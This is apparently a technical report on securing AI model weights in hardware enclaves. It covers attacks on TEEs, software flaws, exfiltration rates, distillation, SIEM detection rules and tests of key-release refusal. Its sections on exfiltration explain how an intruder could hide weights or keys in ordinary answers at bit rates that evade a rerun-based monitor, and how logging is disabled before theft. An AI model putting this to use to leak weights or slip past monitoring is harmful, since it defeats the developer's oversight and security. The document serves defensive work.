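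The scheme fails if someone gets the seed. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from Milan, the first EPYC generation with SEV-SNP. They installed old firmware with a flaw in how the chip decrypts its start-up code, which let them run their own code on AMD's security processor. The chip blocked software from reading the fuses that hold the seed but not from writing to them, and they used this gap to recover the seed. They could then calculate the signing key for any version, including versions AMD had not yet released.

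Researchers had obtained such secrets from AMD chips before by disturbing the voltage at a precise moment during start-up, which required opening the server. Shen and Qin needed only to control the host and replace its firmware, which an administrator can do through the remote-management controller. A host operator that used this attack would appear to run the latest firmware for as long as verifiers trusted the chip.

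AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls the first step a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021, and states that it is impossible on modern firmware. When the researchers reported the second step in April 2026, an AMD expert replied that no action was necessary because it depended on the first. This answer is weak because a hostile host can choose to install the old firmware. The flawed code is permanently part of the chip, and the stolen seed lets an attacker forge the version numbers that should have exposed an old installation.

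Shen and Qin tested only Milan. Later generations may protect the seed properly, but AMD has published nothing about how they protect it. A developer should not release valuable keys to Milan servers, even when their attestation shows current firmware.

### What the chipmakers promise

Intel and AMD do not plan to fix TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025) and lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as the affected products.

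In its earlier notice on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel cited a 2021 paper in which it had already described the limits of its memory encryption. Intel did not plan to assign a CVE, the standard identifier for a security flaw, and it advised anyone relying on an enclave to find out how well the machine was physically protected.

The companies sometimes fix attacks outside their stated scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces firmware fixes for another attack that needs physical access, as an extra layer of defence. But according to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change how its current processors encrypt memory.

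Chuang and colleagues accept that the vendors documented these limits, but observe that many applications use enclaves precisely to avoid trusting the operator. One of their targets was BuilderNet, a TDX-based system that assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. A dishonest operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of users undetected. Schneier on Security objects that physical access is part of the threat enclaves are supposed to address.

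Like BuilderNet's users, the developer in the example wants protection from the very people the chipmakers expect to guard the memory modules. The chipmakers were open about this expectation, so TEE.fail arguably doesn't show that they broke a promise. But a service that advertises that "even the operator" cannot read the model promises more than Intel or AMD does.

### Deciding which machines to trust

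Guards and locks are the simplest defence. The Ritual essay describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, with comparable protection at Amazon and Microsoft. An outsider with a TEE.fail device would find it very hard to get in. An insider would find it easier, but would risk leaving traces or being reported by colleagues.

The developer then needs to know that a quote comes from a machine in such a building. Chuang and colleagues suggest a list of approved processors, and some blockchain services have started to use such lists. A thief with a key from an unlisted machine can present only that machine's certificate and platform identifier, so a KMS that checks the list rejects the request. This stops an attacker who uses a second-hand server at home. In the example, the list needs only one entry.

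*Proof of Cloud* is one of two related approaches that try to prove where a machine is without each developer having to inspect it. It combines the TDX quote with a signed statement from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified, and compares the start-up measurements in the two. If they agree, the host cannot have paired a quote from one machine with a TPM statement from another. The prototype ran on Google's TDX servers but would not yet work with SEV-SNP, which measures an enclave only at launch and has no registers to record what loads afterwards.

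An alliance of enclave users, also named Proof of Cloud, instead relies on witnesses who visit a data centre and confirm that a given processor is under the provider's control. According to the Ritual essay, this approach is unlikely to scale because somebody has to verify every processor. The essay also reports that the alliance had not yet deployed the cryptographic proof and continuous monitoring it planned.

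Under Intel's proposed Platform Ownership Endorsement, the operator signs a statement that refers to an identifier for the processor. This identifier changes when the owner resets the processor's enclave settings, so a reset after a suspected theft would make the old endorsement useless to the thief. According to the Ritual essay, Intel had published the specification but not the tools as of mid-2026. Intel has described a later version that would put the endorsement inside the quote, which gives operators a reason to wait. Nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD.

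These methods identify who has the machine but do not show that this party is honest. *Proof of Cloud* assumes that a cloud company would not attack its own servers because the damage to its reputation would outweigh the gain. The assumption is reasonable for a large provider handling an ordinary customer's data. It is weaker when the data is a copy of a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and weaker still when the provider is a small, little-known hosting company.

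| Remedy | Against a thief with a server elsewhere | Against the host operator | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded data centre | None, if the KMS accepts any processor | Little, since the operator employs the guards | Now |
| List of approved processors | Strong | None, if the key comes from a listed machine | Now |
| Proof of location | Strong | None, if the operator certifies the location | Prototype; a small registry based on witnesses |
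| Platform Ownership Endorsement | Strong | None, because the operator signs it | Specified; no tools by mid-2026 |
| Memory encryption that does not repeat | Strong, once the KMS rejects older processors | Strong against recording the memory bus | Research |

Only the last remedy would let the developer distrust the host operator as much as it originally intended. Chuang and colleagues consider combining such encryption with the large protected memory of current servers an open research problem. Fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors offer a mode that checks memory for tampering, which Intel recommends against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode does not stop a device that only reads memory traffic, as in TEE.fail. Other researchers are working on chips whose keys exist only as tiny physical variations in the silicon, which probing tends to destroy, but these will probably take years,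 according to the Ritual essay.

Until better hardware is available, the developer could separate the people who run the server from the people who have physical access to it. It might rent a locked cage in a data centre owned by a third company, inspect the server before day 1, and put only that processor on the KMS's list. The host operator would still administer the machine remotely, but would need help from the building's owner to install a device. This costs more than ordinary server rental, but very little compared with training the model.

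### Legal orders to operators and chipmakers

A government may be able to use a legal order to get what a thief would have to steal. The Ritual essay gives the example of national security letters, which US agencies use to demand records from a company and forbid it from telling the customer. According to the essay, there were more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023.

An order to the host operator alone would yield the encrypted file and whatever passes through systems the operator controls, such as network traffic and, in some clouds, firmware updates. The data key would still protect the weights. The essay argues that a second order, to Intel or AMD, could yield the keys to forge an attestation, and that the two orders together would defeat the enclave.

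The essay acknowledges that this second step is speculative, and it cites no case of it happening. The step is technically plausible, since CENSUS also found that Intel can derive the private key behind a processor's certificate. Whether a government could legally compel it is less certain. A national security letter demands records, and it is unclear whether one could force a chipmaker to hand over a signing key or an operator to install altered firmware. A government might have other powers to do this, which vary by country.

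A government can also seek model weights more directly, by ordering the developer to hand them over. An enclave offers no protection against such an order. It better protects customers' prompts, which the developer may be unable to read even if a court asks for them.

Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency for Google's enclaves before moving to Apple, describes the purpose of confidential computing as "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive", in a passage quoted in the Ritual essay. She considers it a mistake to treat the technology as a way to stop trusting the host. On this view, an enclave removes the easy ways of reading a model, such as copying it from memory with an administrator's account, and leaves those that need a device, a rare firmware flaw or the cooperation of several companies.

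That is a useful improvement, and the evidence supports it better than the claim that the host operator no longer matters. A developer can use it in planning by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend and how many people would have to keep quiet. In the example, one technician with $1,000 of equipment and an administrator's password could be enough if the host operator runs both the server and the building. If another company controls the cage, the attacker needs accomplices in two organisations.

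## How weights can leak from approved systems

A developer's model can be stolen or copied even if the enclave hardware is fully secure. A thief may find a copy of the weights outside the enclave, exploit a bug in software the developer approved, or send the weights out hidden in ordinary answers. A competitor may not need the weights, because it can train its own model on the answers. In all these cases, the attestations remain valid and the KMS log remains accurate.

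### Copies outside the enclave

The 2 TB file in the example is the last of many copies. During training, a developer regularly saves checkpoints so that it can resume after a crash. With Adam, a common training method, a checkpoint typically stores each weight and two running averages for it at four bytes each, or about 12 TB for a trillion parameters. A developer that keeps one checkpoint a day during a 90-day training run ends up with 90. Stealing any one of the last few would give a thief a model nearly as good as the finished one.

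After training ends, researchers copy the model to their own cluster, testers copy it to evaluation machines, engineers make compressed versions, and backup systems duplicate all of these. The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic covers only inference, not training, fine-tuning or research.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the unencrypted originals. This is hard because storage systems keep snapshots and replicas, and deleting a file often leaves its data on the disk. It is easier to have the training servers encrypt each checkpoint with its own data key before writing it to storage. Destroying that key then makes every copy of the checkpoint unreadable, including forgotten backups. This doesn't help if someone has already copied the weights from the training servers' memory.

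The developer can't destroy copies that its researchers still need, but it can keep them encrypted and make researchers request the data key from the KMS. If the research machines aren't enclaves, the record of each key release will contain only an account name, which is still better than no record.

For models that need SL4 or SL5, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest an alternative, which is to train the model inside an enclave so that even the developer's own staff have no direct access to the weights. They don't provide a design for this.

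For the example's model, this isn't yet practical. Training with Adam takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 16 TB in total, not counting working data. That would fill the memory of 88 B200 GPUs, and large training runs use thousands of GPUs to finish in a reasonable time. Confidential mode on Blackwell covers only the eight GPUs in one server, and even with Rubin, whose racks hold 72 GPUs, a large run would need many racks.

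Fine-tuning in an enclave is closer to practical. Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned a model this way on one H100 and lost only about 2% of speed. A developer could run the last stage of training in an enclave, so that the exact weights its customers use never exist unencrypted outside one. However, a thief with an earlier checkpoint could repeat the fine-tuning. For a model with a trillion parameters, encrypting every checkpoint and restricting access to the keys seems the realistic choice today.

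If a stolen copy turns up, a watermark can help the developer trace it. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) slightly changed some of the weights in one layer of a model to hide 128 bits, enough to identify a data centre and a time. Adding the mark took 0.1 seconds on one GPU, and they could still read it without errors after fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens. They did not test it against deliberate removal. Each marked copy also has a different hash, so the developer would have to publish several hashes for customers who check receipts.

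The KMS log doesn't record any of these thefts, because reading an unencrypted copy requires no key. A storage system's access log may show who read the file, but only if the developer keeps such logs for research clusters and backups as well as for its main store.

### Bugs in approved software

The loader in the example may be small, but it depends on much larger software. The enclave also contains a Linux kernel, GPU drivers, PyTorch (a library that does the model's calculations), a serving program, and parsers that convert customers' text and images into numbers. An intruder who takes over a program with access to the weights gets the same access. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lists vulnerable inference code inside the confidential virtual machine among the threats Nvidia's design does not stop.

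Customers can attack this software through their requests, and the host operator can attack it by posing as an outside service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of bugs in the code that reads replies from the KMS, TLS connections and DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses.

A recent flaw in vLLM, the serving program, shows how such attacks could succeed. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that a malicious image sent with a request could let the sender run code on the server. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw, which also affected several Red Hat products. The entry gained new Red Hat security notices in late June 2026, almost five months after it first appeared.

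Other flaws involved malicious model files. A model can include its own program code, which a vLLM setting is supposed to block. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22807*, some of this code could still run as the server started. After vLLM's developers fixed this, two vLLM files still ignored the setting until version 0.18.0, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27893*. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944*, which appears to cover the same flaw, traces it to an incomplete fix of a 2025 vulnerability. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) also reports that a security check on model files disappeared when Python ran in its optimised mode.

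The flaws in handling model files are less dangerous in the example, because the loader's checksums reject a file that the host has altered. They would be more dangerous if the developer had built its model on files from a public website. Any customer who could send a picture could exploit the image flaw, so a developer with a text-only model should leave image decoders out of the build.

Attestation would not reveal that the software ignored the setting. A verifier could confirm that the software and settings exactly matched the approved ones, including the setting that forbade outside code, but the server would still run that code.

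Fixing these flaws took four versions of vLLM. For each version, the developer would have had to approve a new measurement, restart the server and release the key again. Running for 30 days without a restart is therefore safe only if nobody finds a serious flaw in that time. For models at SL5, Pattern Labs and Anthropic repeat RAND's advice to employ experts who search for unknown flaws. The developer can also limit the damage by denying most of the software access to the weights, as in Anthropic's design with a small trusted loader.

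The KMS log would not show a break-in of this kind, but each release record identifies the software, so the developer can later use the log to find every server that ran a flawed version. The use records may contain the malicious request, but an intruder who controls the enclave can falsify every record made after that request.

### How long it takes to send out 2 TB

An intruder inside the enclave still has to get the weights out. The developer can't close the connection, because the enclave must send answers to customers, but the developer can limit how much data leaves. At 10 GB a day, copying out 2 TB of weights would take 200 days. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out that a theft lasting months or years may not be worthwhile, because the model may have lost its value by the end.

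Compressing model weights makes them faster to steal. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training, so the thief can compress the weights much more than a server running the model could. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter. After retraining, it scored 54.9% on MMLU, compared with 56.5% for the original. They call this 16-fold compression, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

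Brown and colleagues retrained a seven-billion-parameter model on less data, and it did much worse, with its score falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter. They also suggest that compression of 100-fold or more may be possible for larger models. They base this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not fully test such a model, so the 100-fold figures here are a pessimistic assumption.

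| Outbound limit | Uncompressed | Compressed 14-fold | Compressed 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server, 10 GB a day | 200 days | 14 days | 2 days |
| Ten servers, 10 GB a day each | 20 days | 34 hours | 5 hours |
| One server, 1 GB a day | 2,000 days | 143 days | 20 days |

An attacker can steal the weights faster by using several servers, because each can send a different part of the file. A developer's servers often run the same approved software, so one bug may expose all of them. With 1,000 servers and 14-fold compression, each server would need to leak only 143 MB, which takes about 21 minutes at 10 GB a day per server. The developer should therefore also set a combined limit for all servers that run the same model.

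The example server could work with a much lower limit. If an average answer has 500 words, or about 3 kB of text, the server sends 0.5 GB of answers a day. Use records of 1 kB each add less than 0.2 GB, so a limit of 1 GB a day would be enough for text. Brown and colleagues assume 1.5 MB per image, so if one answer in ten included an image, the server would send about 26 GB a day. They suggest generating images and speech on separate machines, so that the server with the language model's weights only has to send text.

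A slow theft also gives the developer more time to notice it. Suppose the security team has a 5% chance of detecting the theft each day. The thief's chance of finishing undetected is then 0.95 multiplied by itself once for each day:

| Length of theft | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 90% |
| 14 days | 49% |
| 200 days | About 1 in 29,000 |

Brown and colleagues assume that a theft has only a 0.1% chance of being detected each day. At that rate, even the 200-day theft would succeed 82% of the time, so a limit does little unless someone is also looking for the theft.

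The outbound limit has to be enforced outside the enclave, because an intruder who controls the enclave could switch off a limit there. In the example, all traffic passes through the host, so a dishonest host operator could collect the weights on its own disk without sending anything out of the building. The limit therefore works against outsiders unless the operator cooperates with them. The developer would need its own network device, and even that would not detect data that stayed on the host.

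The KMS log would show nothing unusual, but a device that counts outgoing traffic would show a theft that exceeded the limit. It could also reveal a smaller theft if the developer compared the count with the answer lengths in the use records.

### Checking answers by running them again

A patient thief could stay under the limit by hiding data in normal-looking answers, a technique called steganography. Rinberg and colleagues propose detecting it by rerunning some of the requests on a separate, trusted server.

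A language model usually chooses each token at random from several likely ones, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. With the same weights, prompt and seed, the trusted server should choose almost the same tokens. It can check all the tokens of a finished answer at once, which Rinberg and colleagues say typically gives 3 to 10 times the throughput of generating them one by one. It needs to check only a random sample of answers, as long as the thief cannot predict which ones.

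The match is not exact, because GPUs round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. When two tokens are almost tied, the rounding can change which one the model picks. A thief can hide data in these small differences, so the check limits the leak but does not stop it completely.

Rinberg and colleagues estimate that less than 0.5% of the outgoing information from a model with 30 billion parameters could carry hidden data, which would slow a thief by a factor of at least 200. They estimate that stealing a 1 TB model from a busy service would take more than 200 days instead of about one day.

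The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1%, while its introduction gives 0.01%. The difference matters if the rate applies to each token. With an average of 600 tokens per answer, the example server produces about 100 million tokens a day, so the security team would get up to about a million false flags a day at the first rate and about 10,000 at the second.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, address the false alarms by combining evidence from many answers. In their tests, 41 to 87% of ordinary answers contained at least one token that didn't match, so they also check how close the two leading tokens were. Rounding is a less likely explanation for a mismatch when the two were not nearly tied.

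In simplified form, suppose that 10% of ordinary answers contain such a clear mismatch. The monitor starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by 5.5 after an answer with a clear mismatch and by 0.5 after an answer without one. For ordinary traffic, the average multiplier is:

0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

The score therefore does not grow on average. If every second answer has a clear mismatch, starting with the first, the score reaches 315 at the ninth answer, above the alarm threshold of 200. With the paper's settings, the chance that the monitor ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%. This guarantee holds only while prompts and software stay similar to those used to calibrate the monitor.

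| Traffic | Test runs with an alarm within 250 answers | Median answers before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic, four models | 0% | None |
| A thief without the seed, four models | 100% | 6 to 14 |
| A thief with the seed, Qwen3-32B, 0.026 bits per token | 100% | 85 |
| A thief with the seed, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 0.030 bits per token | 0% | None |

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the 2025 rule as an alarm that went off at the first token it rated dangerous. It flagged nearly all the ordinary traffic and missed the thief who lacked the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine flags over time, so this result shows that their rule needs a better way to combine them. It does not refute the idea of rerunning requests.

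The result for a thief with the seed is more relevant here, because an intruder who has taken over the inference server would probably have the seed, which the server uses to choose tokens. At 0.030 bits per token, the example server would leak about 400 kB a day, so leaking all 143 GB of compressed weights would take roughly a thousand years.

Small secrets could still leak through the model's answers, as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge. The 256-bit data key would fit into about 14 answers at that rate. A thief with the key could then decrypt a stolen copy of the encrypted file without sending any weights through the answers. The loader should therefore erase the data key as soon as it has decrypted the weights, and never share it with the serving program.

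Rerunning requests makes secrecy harder to maintain. The trusted server needs its own copy of the weights, so the example would need a second enclave and a second release record. The server also needs the full prompts, answers and seeds, because requests can't be rerun from use records that contain only hashes. The developer could encrypt the full records for the second enclave and let only the results leave it.

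Those results are the only log likely to show this kind of theft, because the release records would be correct and the use records would list ordinary requests with answers of normal length.

### Training another model on the answers

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but many forbid customers to do it.

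Distillation gives the competitor a new model with different weights. Brown and colleagues note that such models usually perform significantly worse than the original. Some attacks recover actual weights through ordinary queries. Carlini and colleagues (2024) extracted a model's exact final layer this way, though that is a small part of a large model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude models without permission. According to Anthropic, the companies made more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The example server would need about three months to handle that many requests. Each account made fewer than 700 requests on average, which would not look unusual for a business customer.

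MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, according to *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (The Hacker News, 2026). Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the three companies using request metadata, IP addresses and other signs of shared infrastructure. These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and outsiders cannot check most of the evidence.

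Distillation continued after February. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity up to August, lists it as one of seven areas of misuse. The report's only case involving Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models was a case of distillation.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) said early evidence suggested that new measures had reduced the data distillers collected by about 90 to 99%. The measures mainly protect the reasoning that Claude writes out before it answers, which is especially useful for training another model. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists restrictions on moving this reasoning between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks suspicious requests, and bans and usage caps for repeat offenders. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands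 of accounts, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

The reduction applies to reasoning, so it is weaker evidence of how many ordinary answers competitors still collect. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that the results come from Anthropic's own evaluations and that the company doesn't know how long the measures will work. Anthropic also bills customers for some blocked requests, including legitimate ones. It reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 173 wrongly blocked requests a day for the traffic in the example.

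An enclave cannot prevent distillation, because a distiller uses the model just as any other customer does. The KMS releases the key to the approved loader, the loader answers requests from valid accounts, and the receipts are genuine. A request for programming help looks the same whether the customer wants the program or wants to train a model on the answer.

Distillation leaves no trace in the KMS log, so the developer has to look for patterns across many requests and accounts. If the developer can't read prompts, it can run a classifier inside the enclave and add only the result to each use record. Use records can also show a sudden rise in requests or a rapid move to a new model. The developer needs its own records of sign-ups, payments and internet addresses to link thousands of accounts to one company.

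## Use in security operations

An unplanned key release or a changed policy shows up in the developer's logs, unlike distillation. A developer with one server could check these logs by hand, but a developer with 100 servers needs a SIEM, the system a security team uses to collect logs and raise alerts.

### What the security team receives

In the virtual-machine version of its reference design, Nvidia sends the SIEM eight pieces of information about attestations and key releases:

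| Field | What an analyst can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Identity of the virtual machine | Which server asked for the key |
| Image version | Which build the server was supposed to run |
| Measurement ID | Which software the server attested to |
| Policy version | Which rules applied at the time |
| Decisions | Whether the verifier accepted the evidence and the KMS released the key |
| Time | Whether the request fits a planned restart |
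| Identity of the verifier | Which service checked the evidence |
| Failure reason | Whether a refusal looks like a fault or an attack |

Nvidia's container version, from June 2026, includes a hash of the container image and the ID of a runtime policy instead of the image version and measurement. Both versions keep prompts, answers, keys, customer data and confidential model names out of the SIEM.

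Without model names, an analyst could see that a server received a key but not which model the key was for, because neither list of fields includes a key ID. In Nvidia's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces*, the key service reports a key ID and a request ID with each decision. The developer should send both to the SIEM and keep the list that matches keys to models somewhere else.

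The team can also use ordinary operating data. Nvidia's host metrics include firmware state and GPU mode. Its metrics from inside the enclave include throughput, delay and errors, but exclude prompts. A GPU that leaves confidential mode should trigger a security alert as well as a repair ticket. However, the host operator collects the host metrics and could falsify them.

### Joining records from five systems

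A release record shows that a server received the key, but not whether anyone had planned to start that server. The team can find out by joining the record with four others:

| Record | Who keeps it | What links it to the other records |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment approval | The developer's release system | Server, measurement and permitted time |
| Attestation decision | The verifier | Server, measurement and request ID |
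| Key release | The KMS | Request ID and key ID |
| Download of the encrypted file | The storage service | Downloading account, file and time |
| Outbound traffic | The developer's network device | Server address and time |

Cloud logs don't always contain the identifiers needed to match releases to deployments. In the sample entries of AWS's *Logging API calls for the Nitro Enclaves with Amazon CloudTrail*, the enclave's ID begins with the ID of the virtual machine that started it, but no field gives a deployment number. The team therefore has to match them by machine, image and time.

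Azure's key vault log has a field for an ID that connects records from different systems. Microsoft says the caller may omit the ID, and the field is blank in Microsoft's sample entry. A hostile caller could also copy the ID of a legitimate request. The KMS in the example can avoid both problems by creating the request ID itself and passing it to the verifier.

The logs also arrive at different times. Microsoft makes key vault logs available within ten minutes, while AWS logs take about five minutes on average. A rule that looks for a missing record has to wait for the slowest log, or it will raise false alarms. But the deployment approval should exist before the release, so the SIEM can look for it as soon as the release record arrives.

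A missing record can have a harmless explanation. If a server receives the key without downloading the file, the host may have kept the encrypted file on its disk. A download without a key release is more worrying, because someone may be collecting the encrypted file and hoping to get the key later.

Outbound traffic is easier to judge because an inference server needs to contact only a few services. In Nvidia's *Network and Service Integration*, the firewall lets the virtual machine connect to the verifier and the key service and, if needed, to file storage and a licensing or telemetry service. It blocks general internet access, and nobody can log in through SSH, the usual tool for remote administration. An attempt to connect anywhere else should raise an alert, and false alarms should be rare once the list of allowed destinations is complete.

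### One hundred servers restarted every week

Suppose the developer runs its model on 100 servers like the one in the example and restarts each once a week to install updates. It should see 100 key releases a week, or about 14 a day.

A simple alarm could count the releases, but server crashes also cause releases. If each server crashes about once in 100 days, the log will contain one extra release on an average day. An alarm set at three extra releases a day would go off about once every 12 days because of crashes alone. It would also miss a single stolen release about three times out of four.

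Matching each release to an approval works much better. Each approval names one server and one measurement, is valid for an hour and can be used once. Suppose build B is current and the SIEM receives these records one night:

| Release | Approval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 02:07, server 37, build B | Server 37, build B, 02:00–03:00 | Match |
| 02:31, server 37, build B | The same approval, already used | Alert |
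| 04:12, server 61, build B | None, but its heartbeats stopped at 04:02 | Alert, probably a crash |
| 05:05, server 12, build A | Server 12, build B, 05:00–06:00 | Alert, wrong build |

The count for that day might still be normal. With one crash a day, the team has about one of these alerts to investigate daily, which is manageable. If 2% of approvals contain a clerical error, that adds two false alarms a week, which is also manageable.

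If the developer automatically approved a restart whenever a server's heartbeats stopped, the host operator could obtain an approval at any time by switching the server off. Matching also can't expose an operator who uses a forged attestation during a planned restart, because the false release takes the place of the real one.

### Detection rules and their false alarms

Five other events deserve their own rules:

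| Event | Likely false alarm | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the key-release policy | A planned software update | The exact change and who approved it |
| The KMS releases a key to a retired measurement | An approved return to an older version | Whether the live policy still accepts it |
| The KMS or verifier refuses one server three times in ten minutes | A wrong setting or expired certificate | The failure reason, and whether other servers have the same problem |
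| One machine identity appears in two places | A server that has moved or changed address | Whether both copies send heartbeats |
| Someone switches off logging | Maintenance | Who gave the command and what happened afterwards |

Some of these rules already exist for AWS. Elastic, which makes security-monitoring software, has a rule called *AWS KMS Key Policy Updated via PutKeyPolicy* that raises an alert after every successful key policy edit unless an AWS service made it. Elastic warns that teams edit policies legitimately when they add users, change keys or share access between accounts. It advises analysts to check whether any newly permitted accounts belong to the organisation.

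The rule does not cover failed attempts to edit a policy, even though few people have a reason to attempt an edit. It also covers only policy edits, so AWS's grants need a second rule.

The KMS should not release a key to an enclave with a retired measurement if the developer has removed that measurement from the policy. An alert usually means that someone put the measurement back or never removed it. Trail of Bits notes that changes to AWS's KMS take time to spread through its systems, so a release shortly after the removal may be harmless. The SIEM should keep its own list of retired measurements, because otherwise an intruder who restored one in the KMS would also prevent the alert.

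Refusals are harder to interpret. AWS logs failed decryption requests as well as successful ones, as a sample entry in AWS's *Decrypt* shows. The cause can be an ordinary configuration mistake, such as the wrong API key, which Intel advises customers of its verification service to check for when attestation fails. If all 100 servers fail for the same reason, a certificate has probably expired. If one server presents five different measurements in an hour, someone may be trying altered loaders. The SIEM needs the verifier's log to distinguish these cases, since a request that fails attestation may never reach the KMS.

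The rule for duplicate machines depends on the platform identifier in each attestation. In the example, one enclave uses all eight GPUs in a server, so the same identifier should never appear in two sets of heartbeats at once. A thief who used a stolen signing key while the real server was running would trigger this rule. The internet address is weaker evidence because the thief could send requests through the host operator's network.

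Switching off logging can be the first step of an attack. *Disable or Modify Tools*, by MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, describes how the hacking group APT29 disabled auditing on Microsoft 365 accounts before stealing emails from them. Elastic's *AWS CloudTrail Log Suspended* raises an alert when someone stops an AWS log, and Elastic recommends that only emergency roles have permission to do so.

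MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Disable or Modify Cloud Logs* (2025) covers two further methods, deleting the log's configuration and redirecting its output. It lets the team list the roles that may change logging. This reduces false alarms, but an intruder who stole an account with one of those roles might go unnoticed. For 100 servers, where logging changes are rare, it is safer to investigate every change.

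Logging can also stop without anyone giving a command to stop it. The developer can check for this by having a test server request a harmless key every hour. If the SIEM receives no record of the request within, say, 15 minutes, some part of the logging system has failed or someone has interfered with it.

Elastic's detection rule *AWS KMS Customer Managed Key Disabled or Scheduled for Deletion* covers the loss of a key. Its medium severity is too low for a wrapping key that protects a valuable model, because losing that key could make the weights permanently unreadable. Trail of Bits recommends a waiting period before deletion that gives the team enough time to react, and organisation-wide policies that forbid deletion.

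### Refusing a key and detecting its release

These alerts cannot undo the theft of a key. A thief can copy a 32-byte key in a fraction of a second, while the record may take minutes to reach the SIEM. If the thief already has the encrypted file, disabling the key after the alert does not protect those weights.

The KMS should therefore make as many of these checks as possible before it releases a key. For example, it could require an unused deployment approval. It would then refuse the second request from server 37 at 02:31, instead of the request causing an alert several minutes later. However, the deployment system would become another target for attackers and another service that has to work before a server can start.

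Detection is still necessary, because an intruder who controls the KMS can remove its conditions for releasing the key. The SIEM should repeat the approval check using records that KMS administrators cannot change. Some signs of intrusion appear only after the key is released, such as a second set of heartbeats or an outbound connection to an unknown address.

### Tests that should end without a key

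Before it puts real weights on the servers, the developer can find out whether the KMS refuses keys when it should. Nvidia's acceptance tests begin by confirming that an approved machine receives a harmless sample key. This matters because a KMS that was broken and refused every request would pass most of the other tests:

| Test | Correct result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Start an unapproved image | No key | The image could copy the weights to the host |
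| Change the firmware, disk image, launch policy or number of processors | No key | The machine no longer matches what the developer reviewed |
| Take a GPU out of confidential mode | No key | The host could read the weights in that GPU's memory |
| Remove the certificate data or let them expire | No key | The verifier can't tell whether the chip is still trustworthy |
| Disconnect the KMS or make its policy refuse | No key | A fallback would bypass the policy and the log |
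| Disable the model's key | No key at the next start | The developer has withdrawn permission |
| Replace a key with a new one | The old key no longer works | An old approval could otherwise still open the model |
| Try SSH, a debugger or a memory dump | No access to the model or its key | An administrator could otherwise read them |

The verifier refuses any difference from the reviewed configuration, even one that may look harmless, such as a change in the number of processors. If it accepted harmless differences, someone would have to list them, and an attacker would try to get a dangerous one onto the list. Refusing every difference is simpler, and the only drawback is that each change needs a new review.

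The memory-dump test differs from the others because a running machine already has the weights. The host uses its virtualisation software to copy the machine's memory to a file, and the test succeeds if the file contains nothing readable.

Nvidia's container version adds a test for Kubernetes, the software that decides which machine runs each container. A Kubernetes setting called the runtime class makes a container start inside a confidential virtual machine. If the setting is missing or wrong, Kubernetes might start the loader as an ordinary program that the host can read, so the loader must not receive the key.

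The reason for a refusal also matters. If an engineer starts an altered image while the KMS is offline, the server gets no key, but this does not show that the verifier would reject the image. When an operator tests an altered image, Nvidia asks them to keep a record of the refusal together with the image or measurement that caused it.

Different parts of the system report different failures. If a launch setting is missing, the host's software may stop the launch before attestation begins, leaving no record of the attempt in the developer's verifier or KMS. If an approved restart produces no attestation request, the team has to ask the host operator for its launch log.

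The developer should repeat the tests whenever it changes the system. After every update to the verifier or KMS, Nvidia requires tests that should succeed and tests that should fail, and asks the operator to check that the right log entries appeared. These checks are worth automating because an update could cause the KMS to approve every request while the service appears to work normally.

### When the KMS or verifier fails

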